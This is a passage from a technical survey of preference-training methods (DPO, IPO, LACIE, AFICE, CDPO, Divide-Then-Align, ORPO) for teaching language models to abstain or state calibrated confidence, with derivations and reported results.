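If the reference model is equally likely to give the answer or abstain, and the answer is preferred in 60% of pairs, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ makes the answer 58 times as likely as the abstention. SFT on the same labels would use the answer as the target in 60% of examples and the abstention in 40%, so an unconstrained model would minimise the loss by answering 60% of the time.

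Making $\beta$ smaller weakens the pull towards the reference model and makes the factor more extreme. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that in the limiting case, with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward.

The formula fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the loss does not constrain the probability of responses outside the pairs. A policy that almost always says "Melbourne" can therefore have the same loss as one that almost always abstains, if the ratio between the probabilities of "Sydney" and the abstention is the same in both.

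### Labels that all point one way

In Cheng and colleagues' recipe, each question has a single label, so its pairs all favour answering or all favour abstaining. If $q=1$, the loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows and has no minimum. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.693 at a margin of 0, 0.313 at 10 and 0.007 at 50. The reference model affects how quickly the loss falls but does not stop it. Training stops when the designer ends it, when the weight on each pair becomes small, or when shared parameters prevent the margin from growing further.

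Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO, does have a stopping point. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse its loss in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. For one pair, the loss amounts to $(m-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. For a question with an answer and an abstention, it is lowest at $m=(q-\frac12)/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching that minimum would multiply the odds by 148 if the labels were one-sided and by 2.7 if the majority were 60%. None of the honesty experiments described earlier used IPO.

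Mixed labels return when a policy cannot tell questions apart. It has to use one margin for the whole group, so $q$ becomes the share of the group labelled known. If the model answers each question in a group correctly 95% of the time, about 60% of the questions pass a test requiring ten correct answers out of ten, and at $\beta=0.1$ the optimum multiplies the odds of answering by 55. If the accuracy is 92%, only 43% pass and the factor is 0.07, which is more than 700 times smaller.

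The same calculation applies to the DPO model of Kusuma and colleagues, whose training data had about 20 answerable questions for every unanswerable one. If each question supplied one pair and $\beta$ was 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of answering by more than 10 trillion for a policy that could not tell the two kinds of question apart. SFT on the same labels would leave that policy with about a 5% chance of abstaining. The real models could presumably tell some questions apart, but the DPO model still abstained far less often than the SFT model, which matches the direction of the calculated effect.

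### A rule for choosing, with no reliable probability attached

Let $R$ be the reference model's odds of giving the answer against abstaining. At the optimum, the answer is more likely than the abstention when

$$q>\frac{1}{1+R^{\beta}}.$$

If the reference model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, the cut-off is 0.5. If it is a million times as likely to answer, the cut-off at $\beta=0.1$ falls to 0.20, so at least 80% of the pairs have to favour abstention for it to become the likelier response. With the same odds and $\beta=1$, the cut-off is about one in a million. This is another reason for the warm-up in Cheng and colleagues' recipe, which gives the reference model a realistic chance of abstaining before DPO begins.

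The model therefore learns a decision rule from these pairs rather than a calibrated probability, for two reasons. First, $q$ is the share of labels that favour answering, which differs from accuracy because the knowledge threshold has already turned accuracy into a yes or no. Second, DPO exaggerates that share by raising its odds to the power $1/\beta$. A model trained this way might abstain in 2% of samples on one question and 98% on another, even though its accuracy on the two differs by only a few points.

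Some of the information can still be recovered by comparing the trained model with the reference model. At the optimum, $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals $q$, so anyone with both models could calculate the margin and recover the share of labels. They would still have to convert that share into accuracy. When the labels are one-sided and the model can tell the questions apart, the recovered share would approach 0 or 1 as training continued.

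### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose that on an unknown question "I don't know" drops from 20% to 10% and "Sydney" from 50% to 5%. The difference rises from 0 to 1.6, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. But the model now abstains half as often, and the total probability of all other responses has risen from 30% to 85%.

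Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", and other researchers have reported it repeatedly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell on test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows a case in which both fell in a small Pythia model while the gap between them widened.

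This could not happen in the simplified policy with separate scores, where every update raises the chosen response's probability. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result, in which a response gains probability in one update if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy implies. When they trained on a single pair, the chosen response rose, the rejected one fell and unrelated responses barely moved, but many chosen responses lost probability when they trained on many pairs at once. They attribute this to updates on one response also changing the probabilities of responses with similar meanings.

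Razin and colleagues found that training on a single prompt can make the preferred answer less likely. They trained three models to prefer one word to another in reply to a statement, such as "No" over "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each word by one number on a scale from denial to agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". It scores a word by multiplying this number by its internal state $h$, also a single number. Training the network to prefer "No" to "Never" increases $h$. Each unit of increase lowers the score of "Never" by two and "No" by one, but raises the score of "Yes" by one. Real networks use thousands of numbers, but the analysis by Razin and colleagues has the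 same structure. The more similar the model's representations of the two responses, the more the probability of the chosen one tends to fall, and the words that gain are those whose representations align with the difference between the two.

This theory predicts less displacement for honesty pairs than for pairs of similar responses, because an answer and an admission of ignorance have little in common. But two features of the data could increase displacement. The same abstention sentence is chosen for some questions and rejected for others, so training on known questions can lower its probability on unknown questions that the model represents similarly. Some answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it may be Sydney", also resemble abstentions.

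The damage depends on where the probability goes. If it moves from "I don't know" to "I'm not certain", the model is as honest as before, but a correct answer has fewer harmless substitutes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point about mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and earlier studies found that DPO tended to lower performance. The same should hold for the known questions in honesty data.

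Training can also shift probability from abstentions to the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences intended to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This result concerns harmful requests rather than gaps in knowledge, but it shows that marking refusals as preferred in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse more often.

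DPO also pushes down the rejected response, and most of the freed probability moves to whichever response is already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland named this the "squeezing effect". *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it as lowering the probability of every response except that one. For honesty pairs, the effect would help if the abstention was already the most likely response and harm if another wrong answer was.

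The same work reviews an argument that the fall is inevitable. If the chosen responses were an ordinary sample from the reference model, their average shift in log-probability would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0,$$

because a Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative. Any change in the policy would then lower the average. But the chosen responses in honesty pairs are not an ordinary sample, because a script selects them by label. If the reference model abstains on an unknown question 20% of the time, training can raise this to 90%, and the chosen response's log-probability rises by 1.5. The argument therefore doesn't show that displacement is inevitable here.

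A chosen response that starts losing probability may not recover. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked chosen responses through four passes over the training data. Of those that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Cheng and colleagues trained for only one pass, which limits this cumulative decline.

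### The added likelihood term

The most common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, as Cheng and colleagues did. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration on reasoning tasks. They trained Llama-2-70b-chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampling 30 solutions per problem and pairing solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. The loss had the same form as Cheng and colleagues', but with $\alpha$ set to 1 instead of 0.01.

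The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training under plain DPO but rose with the likelihood term, while the gap to the rejected solutions still widened. Accuracy after one round was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. Running SFT on the chosen solutions before plain DPO gave 60.3%, so a warm-up cannot replace the term in this setting.

The gradient shows why the extra term works and how small its effect was in the honesty experiment. For a chosen response of $N$ tokens, the term adds a push of $\alpha/N$ to the chosen response alone. If Cheng and colleagues' abstention sentence had 20 tokens, the push was 0.0005, a hundredth of DPO's initial weight of 0.05. The push was a tenth of that initial weight for a two-token answer, and would have been a fifth for a 100-token solution with Pang and colleagues' setting. It doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so it matters more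 late in training, but in the 20-token case DPO's weight would not fall that low until the margin reached about 53.

Even the small SFT term may have helped. Cheng and colleagues added it after seeing faulty abstention sentences, which displacement of the intended sentence would produce. They did not report that sentence's probability during training, so this is an interpretation. In principle, a larger $\alpha$ would also pull the odds back towards the share of labels, because SFT alone would settle there.

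Later work has found limits to adding an SFT term. In the refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues, removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the loss of refusals better than adding the term did. They scored similarity using the model's internal representations of the two responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a variant of DPO with an SFT term and found that the term largely stopped the probability of the chosen responses from declining, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target. The study had no comparison without the term, so it cannot show how much decline the term prevented.

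Another approach, SquaredDPO, strengthens the pull towards the reference model on a chosen response when its probability falls. It comes from the study that followed responses through four passes. With SquaredDPO, only 4.21% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass kept becoming less likely through the next three. No one appears to have tested SquaredDPO or the similarity filter on honesty pairs.

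### Calibration after DPO

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets to measure the calibration of three chat models trained with DPO. They defined confidence as the probability of the most likely answer letter, after rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one. Expected calibration error was 0.20 for a Tülu model based on Llama 3.1, 0.16 for Olmo 2 and 0.20 for a Mistral model. All three models answered about 62–63% of the questions correctly, and the Tülu model was overconfident.

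Their explanation is "preference collapse". If people prefer one response to another 60% of the time, the trained model favours it much more than 60% of the time, and this exaggeration carries over to answer letters. The optimum derived above exaggerates in the same way, turning a 60% preference into a 98% probability when the reference odds are even and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula also implies that sampling at a temperature of $1/\beta$ would undo the exaggeration when the reference odds are even and each response is a single token. Rescaling with a temperature fitted to data lowered the errors to 0.11, 0.07 and 0.08.

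Fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions helped more in all three models. It lowered the errors to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.07 and raised accuracy by two to four points, so poor calibration after DPO can be repaired. But Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration, so their figures don't show how bad calibration usually is after DPO. They found that Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model was fairly well calibrated. They did not test free-form answers or abstentions.

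In a more controlled comparison, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026, *Know When You're Wrong*) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, DPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method), using the same data from seven benchmarks and the same number of steps. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

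The rejected responses in their DPO data were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for TriviaQA and GSM8K answers, empty strings, rather than the model's own mistakes. None of the pairs contrasted an answer with an admission of ignorance, so the results cannot establish how honesty pairs affect calibration.

| Model | Accuracy, average | AUROC, average | Calibration error, average | AUROC, TriviaQA | Calibration error, TriviaQA |
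|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 | 0.829 | 0.255 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 | 0.908 | 0.050 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 | 0.869 | 0.191 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.851 | 0.172 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO made confidence less reliable, but their results are mixed. The average AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785, almost entirely because of GSM8K, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. Calibration error also fell, which they attribute to higher accuracy. But higher accuracy can't explain the drop on TriviaQA, where calibration error fell by a third although accuracy slipped from 54.2% to 53.3%. The best-supported result is that SFT was clearly better than DPO on both measures.

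On TriviaQA, the model's confidence after DPO looks much like the output of a decision rule. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After DPO, three consecutive groups with accuracies of 27%, 42% and 62% had confidences of practically 0, 0.29 and practically 1. After SFT, three groups with accuracies of 23%, 44% and 64% had confidences of 0.31, 0.46 and 0.64.

These confidence scores came from "Yes" and "No" responses, and some training pairs set one against the other. Such pairs are closer to honesty pairs than the rest of the data, since each response is right for some questions and wrong for others. With the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used, the formula above multiplies the odds by about 3,300 for a 60% majority, so it predicts a sudden jump. However, the model already had such a jump before this training, at an accuracy of roughly 24–34%.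 DPO and GRPO both moved it closer to 50%.

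## What other pairs can be built from uncertainty?

The basic pair lets a model either answer the question or admit ignorance. Neither response suits a question that the model gets right six times in ten, where "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" would be more useful. Some researchers have therefore built pairs that teach degrees of confidence. Others have kept the plain refusal but changed what counts as known to also depend on documents the model can read or images it has to recognise.

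### Confidence as a listener hears it

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to sound sure when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. A response can convey confidence through a number ("I'm 90% sure"), but also through an authoritative tone, extra detail or an invented memory of seeing the film in question. No fixed list of phrases covers all of these, so they used a second model, the listener, to judge how convincing each response sounded. The procedure has six steps:

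1. Draw ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions from Mistral-7B. The prompt asks for a sentence or two that reflects how confident the model is.
2. Extract the short answer from each response with a follow-up prompt, and compare it with the reference answer.
3. Replace the answer in the response with a placeholder and show the result to the listener, also Mistral-7B. Its prompt tells it to pretend to know nothing and to accept or reject the response on phrasing alone.
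4. Count the response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it exceeds 0.66, the median over the training data.
5. Compare responses to the same question and mark the one with the better outcome as chosen.
6. Train on the resulting pairs with DPO for up to 250 steps.

The placeholder is there because a listener tends to accept answers that it would have given itself, whatever their tone. The ranking in the fifth step is

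$$U(\text{right, accepted})=U(\text{wrong, rejected})>U(\text{right, rejected})>U(\text{wrong, accepted}).$$

Four outcomes allow six comparisons. One is a tie, and each of the other five supplied 2,757 pairs, for a total of 13,785. Two of the five compare responses that are both right or both wrong, so they train only how confident the model sounds. For example, if the question is the capital of Australia, "It may be Sydney" beats "It's definitely Sydney". Two others favour a right answer over a confident wrong one. The last, which supplies a fifth of the pairs, oddly trains the model to prefer a hedged wrong answer to a hedged right one, so "It may be Sydney" also beats "It may be Canberra".

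No step labels a question as known or unknown, but the ranking implies a threshold. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and its tone has nothing to do with whether it is right. Take one confident response and one hedged response. The ranking favours the confident one only if both are right, which has probability $p^2$. It favours the hedged one whenever the confident one is wrong, which has probability $1-p$. Confidence therefore wins more often than it loses when

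$$p^2>1-p,$$

or $p>0.62$. Trimming the five kinds of pair to equal numbers changes the exact figure, but the model still learns to hedge on questions that it often gets wrong.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 other TriviaQA questions with the same listener. AUROC here is the probability that the listener rates a right answer as more acceptable than a wrong one. The comparison method used DPO pairs in which the right answer was always preferred to the wrong one, regardless of the listener's ratings.

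| Base model | AUROC before | AUROC, correctness pairs | AUROC, LACIE | Abstained before | Abstained after LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.8% | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 13.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 12.9% | 32.8% |

In the set-up as described, every training response comes from Mistral-7B, even for the Llama models. If so, the Llama models improved by training on another model's responses, which suggests that much of what they learned was how hard a question is in general.

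The rise in abstention is surprising, because every training response contained an answer. Rewarding hedges apparently led the models to go beyond saying "I'm not too sure" and give no answer at all. These abstentions were only moderately well placed. The original Mistral model would have correctly answered 33% of the questions the trained model declined, compared with 62% of the rest. Before training, Mistral answered almost every question and got 55% right. After training, it answered about 75%. Its correct answers fell to 45% of all questions and its wrong ones fell from about 44% to 30%, which is an improvement if a wrong answer is at least 1.7 times as bad as an abstention. Abstention rose much less in the Llama chat models, from 2.9% to 8.5% in the smaller and from 2.3% to 4.6% in the larger.

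### The human study

A model trained and tested with one listener may learn phrases that work only on that listener, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the responses on people. They took 100 TriviaQA questions, half of which the original Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and collected a response to each from both the original model and the trained one. Five Mechanical Turk crowdworkers accepted or rejected the responses in a trivia game where the answers came from a teammate. The rules penalised accepting a wrong answer twice as heavily as rejecting a right one. The analysis excluded responses to questions whose answers the workers already knew.

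| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 79 | 78 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

The paper reports the fall from 32 to 17 as a 47% reduction, which is statistically significant. People accepted 76% of the original model's wrong answers and 41% of the trained model's. The finding that people accepted right answers as often as before is less certain. Acceptance fell by only 3 percentage points, but with 37 right answers per model, the data are compatible with a drop of about 20 points. The counts also don't separate hedged mistakes from outright abstentions, which anyone would reject.

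The training carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on the correctness pairs, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. The tone of confident answers also changed. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model answered December and gave its confidence as 100%, with the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone off-putting.

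LACIE lets the model give a doubtful answer with a warning to the listener instead of refusing. But it needs a listener model and a step that extracts answers, as well as the answer key that the basic pairs already require.

### When to hold a position

Confidence also matters when a user disputes a model's answer. The model should hold its position if it is right and otherwise give way. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) built preference pairs for this situation using a method called AFICE ("Alignment for Faithful Integrity with Confidence Estimation").

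The method first estimates confidence in the question. The model generates the first 60 tokens of 20 responses, and a small trained network predicts the semantic entropy of the full answers from the model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues trained this network on a fifth of the MMLU questions, for which they had measured semantic entropy directly. They used the other four-fifths to build the pairs. The estimate for question $q$ is then adjusted for the particular answer $a$:

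$$\text{conf}(q)=e^{-0.7\,\text{SE}(q)},\qquad \text{conf}(q,a)=\hat\rho^{\,0.3}\cdot\text{conf}(q)$$

The number $\hat\rho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to be low when most of the sampled responses are more probable than $a$. In the earlier example, ten answers split six, three and one, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats and a confidence in the question of 0.53. If $\hat\rho$ is 0.5, confidence in the answer is 0.43.

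The printed formula for $\hat\rho$ sums average log-probabilities, although the explanation describes probabilities, and this can make the adjustment very weak. Suppose $a$ has an average log-probability of −2 per token and a single rival response has −0.1. The printed formula gives a $\hat\rho$ of 0.95, while actual probabilities would give 0.13. Even so, Zhao and colleagues found that right answers were separated from wrong ones better with the adjustment than without it.

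Next comes a short conversation: the question, the model's answer and a user's argument against it. If the model's answer was right, the user argues for a wrong one, and if it was wrong, the user argues for the right one. The model can reply in five ways, from persisting (reply 1) through slight concession (2), neutrality (3) and leaning towards the user (4) to full agreement (5). The chosen replies depend on where the model's confidence ranks among all the conversations:

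| Confidence in the answer | Chosen replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Middle third | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom third | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Pairing each chosen reply with each rejected one gives six pairs per conversation. The neutral reply is chosen in every row, so the pairs don't discourage a model from staying neutral. The cut-offs are also relative, so a model that is right 90% of the time would still learn to lean away from its own answer in a third of the conversations.

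Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on other kinds of reasoning questions, in conversations where the model started out either right or wrong. The score is the average share of conversations that ended with the correct answer. A model that always held its position or always gave way would score 50%. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Method | Mathematics | Formal logic | Common sense | Other reasoning |
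|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 59.8 |
| Semantic entropy at test time, no training | 60.8 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 69.5 |
| AFICE, with the model's own judgement of its answer as confidence | 60.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 65.7 |
| AFICE, with entropy over whole responses | 64.3 | 57.3 | 66.0 | 69.4 |
| AFICE, with its own confidence estimate | 65.2 | 75.2 | 70.9 | 74.2 |

The methods in the last three rows use the same kind of pairs and differ only in how they estimate confidence, so comparing them shows how much that estimate matters. On formal logic, training on a poor estimate raised the score by 1.5 points and training on the best one raised it by almost 25. Measuring semantic entropy at test time, without training, did nearly as well on formal logic, but it required generating many full answers for every question. On Vicuna, AFICE raised the four scores by 9 to 17 points.

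AFICE uses the model's confidence to decide which replies are chosen, so it needs an answer key to write the user's argument but not to label the replies. Without a key for the labels, repeated mistakes are again a problem, because AFICE would train the model to defend them against a user who is right. A script with an answer key could catch these cases by checking the original answer before choosing the replies.

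### Confidence scores attached at random

LACIE and AFICE both start by sampling the model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They were mainly studying PPO and found that its reward models give higher scores to high stated confidence, regardless of the response's quality. They attached a high and a low confidence level to the same response. For good responses, one reward model scored the high-confidence version higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence version higher 89 times. For poor responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374.

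Their extension to DPO, called CDPO, takes an existing set of preference pairs and makes two copies of each response. One copy ends with a random high confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other with a random low one. In the notation of the DPO loss, leaving out the question for brevity, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\frac{w}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}}\Big(\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_w^{\text{high}})-\Delta_\theta(y_w^{\text{low}})]\big)+\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_l^{\text{low}})-\Delta_\theta(y_l^{\text{high}})]\big)\Big),$$

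where $w$ is a weight. The model learns to attach high confidence to chosen responses and low confidence to rejected ones. This needs no sampling, listener or answer key, which makes it by far the cheapest way to teach stated confidence. But "chosen" means only that one response was better than another. If both responses are wrong, the better one still gets the high score, and the label has no connection with how often this particular model answers the question correctly.

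Leng and colleagues compared CDPO with ordinary DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores. Both runs started from a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the starting model had an expected calibration error of 0.18 when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Ordinary DPO on the new data lowered this to 0.12, and CDPO lowered it to 0.05. On TruthfulQA, the error fell from 0.29 to 0.21 with ordinary DPO and to 0.10 with CDPO. Accuracy with CDPO stayed close to that of ordinary DPO.

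The error on SciQ was 0.08 at the start, 0.01 after ordinary DPO and 0.10 after CDPO, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all six test sets. Its figures also show a reduction of about 40% on a set of professional-knowledge questions, where the paper claims more than half.

The result on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, suggests that part of the gain came from lower confidence on all questions. When the CDPO model answered these problems without writing out its reasoning, it got 7.8% of them right with a calibration error of 0.68. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 76%, down from 96% for the starting model but still far above its accuracy. Its AUROC was only 0.62. A pair built from samples could have given a score of 1 out of 10 to a problem that the model solved once in ten attempts.

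Even a well-calibrated confidence score doesn't settle whether the model should answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and compared each model's decisions with the best policy given its stated confidence. Stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is correct, since the penalty doesn't affect what a model knows. But the models failed to abstain even when their confidence was too low to justify the risk. Stated confidence therefore helps most when a user or another program decides how much confidence is enough to accept an answer. A model that must make that decision itself still needs training in when to abstain.

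### Known to the model or to its documents

Many systems search a collection of documents before answering and add the results to the prompt. The basic labels fit these systems poorly because they describe only what the model can answer unaided, and the right passage may make it easy to answer a question that the model never could before. *Divide-Then-Align* therefore treats a question as answerable if the model can answer it unaided or the retrieved passages contain the answer.

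To test the model, the method samples ten answers without any documents and requires all ten to be right. To test the documents, it asks GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, whether the top three Wikipedia passages contain or directly imply the reference answer. On 100 examples, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, while simply searching for the answer's text agreed 76% of the time. The two tests create four cases, each with its own pairs:

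| Where the answer is | Chosen response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model and documents | reference answer | abstention |
| Model only | reference answer | abstention; the model's wrong answer when misled by the documents |
| Documents only | reference answer | abstention; the model's wrong answers with and without the documents |
| Neither | abstention | the model's wrong answers with and without the documents; reference answer |

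Some of these pairs, unlike the basic ones, contrast a right answer with a wrong one. They teach the model to ignore an irrelevant passage or to rely on a good passage instead of its own mistaken belief. Removing all the wrong answers from the training pairs lowered the main score from 64.1% to 58.2%.

The last entry in the table is more questionable. It marks the correct answer as rejected because the model would only be guessing. But under the all-correct rule, this entry also covers questions that the model gets right nine times in ten, if the documents don't help. It therefore trains the model against correct answers that Cheng and colleagues' recipe left unused.

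The starting models had already been fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages, which had left them answering nearly every question. The new loss adds two terms to DPO: an SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 1, and a loss for classifying the question into one of the four cases. The main score is the share of test questions on which the model correctly answered an answerable question or abstained when neither source held the answer. On 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, NQ and WebQuestions (a set of search queries similar to NQ), the score rose from 46.2% to 64.1% with Llama-2-7b, from 51.6% to 64.8% with Llama-2-13b and from 46.1% to 65.5% with Llama-3-8b. Always abstaining would score about 34% with Llama-2-7b.

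From the published rates, we can calculate a fuller breakdown for Llama-2-7b, in percentages of all test questions. "Other answers" are wrong answers plus any lucky guesses on questions that neither source could answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Justified abstentions | Over-refusals | Other answers | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2 | 0 | 0 | 53.8 | 46.2 |
| Without the DPO loss | 25.5 | 26.9 | 35.4 | 12.2 | 52.4 |
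| Without the SFT loss | 35.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 62.5 | 37.1 |
| SFT, with three worked examples in the prompt | 41.5 | 18.2 | 10.4 | 30.0 | 59.7 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 22.2 | 13.8 | 22.1 | 64.1 |

The full method reduced correct answers by about 4 points and other answers by almost 32. If those other answers were all wrong, the method is worthwhile when a wrong answer is at least 1.1 times as bad as an abstention, a much better trade-off than LACIE's. Adding DPO to SFT reversed much of the over-refusal, as it had for Cheng and colleagues, but without the SFT loss the model almost never abstained. SFT with a few examples in the prompt came within 5 points of the full method, so preference training accounts for less of the improvement than the comparison with the starting model suggests.

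Both tests of knowledge were necessary. Labels based only on the documents gave a main score of 58.9%, and labels based only on the model gave 45.8%, slightly below the starting model. The documents matter more than the model's own record in this setting, at least for a model as weak as Llama-2-7b.

The result is sensitive to the size and mix of the training data. The main score was 47.8% with 1,000 pairs, 64.1% with 5,000 and 56.2% with 10,000. Raising the share of training questions that called for abstention from 10% to 70% improved the score from 48.2% to 64.1%, but at 90% it fell to 51.1%. The main results use the best of these settings and come from a single training run, so another run might well do worse.

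Knowledge can also come from a tool, such as a search engine or calculator. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes pairs in which the chosen response honestly abstains when the necessary tool is missing and uses the tool correctly when it is available. The label then depends on whether the model has the tool, which is usually easier to check than whether it has the knowledge.

### Known from an image

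A model may fail to answer a question about an image because it can't make out the image clearly, or because it lacks the necessary knowledge, such as who designed the building shown. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to isolate the second kind of failure. They started with InfoSeek, a set of questions about images that require encyclopedic knowledge, and used another vision-language model to remove unclear images, vague reference answers and questions that could be answered just by looking at the image.

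They then applied the basic recipe to LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. They drew ten answers per question and labelled a question known if at least 70% of its answers were right. For an unknown question, the rejected response was the model's most confident wrong answer. The dataset has 20,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions, about 60% of them known.

After an SFT warm-up, Song and colleagues compared DPO with two related losses that need no reference model. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) raises the chosen response against the rejected one while keeping the model close to the chosen responses. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

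$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ includes the image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the preference term. In the table, "plain" means the model received only the image and the question. "Guided" means the prompt also invited it to say "I don't know" and gave two examples. The figures are percentages of all test questions.

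| Method | 7B plain: correct | 7B plain: abstained when unknown | 7B plain: truthful rate | 7B guided: truthful rate | 13B plain: truthful rate | 13B guided: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 69.4 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 | 64.4 | 73.5 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 | 63.1 | 56.9 | 71.1 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 58.3 | 67.3 | 63.9 | 74.0 |
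| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 76.6 |

The headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, came from CPO on the smaller model with a guided prompt, which invites the model to abstain. Song and colleagues also credit ORPO with the leading score on the smaller model with a plain prompt, but SFT scored 7 points higher. Which method looks best depends largely on the prompt. SFT made the models cautious enough without guidance, and inviting them to abstain made them too cautious. On the larger model, correct answers fell from 34.4% to 27.5% of all questions. CPO and ORPO left the models less cautious, so the invitation improved their results.

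DPO nearly erased what the warm-up had taught, reducing the smaller SFT model's abstention rate on unknown questions with a plain prompt from about 82% to 14%. The earlier analysis of the loss suggests two possible explanations. One is that 60% of the questions were labelled known, so where the model couldn't tell known questions from unknown ones, DPO would exaggerate that majority and favour answering. The other is that the DPO loss had no SFT term, and abstention collapsed without one in *Divide-Then-Align*. The study did not vary either factor, so it can't show which was responsible.

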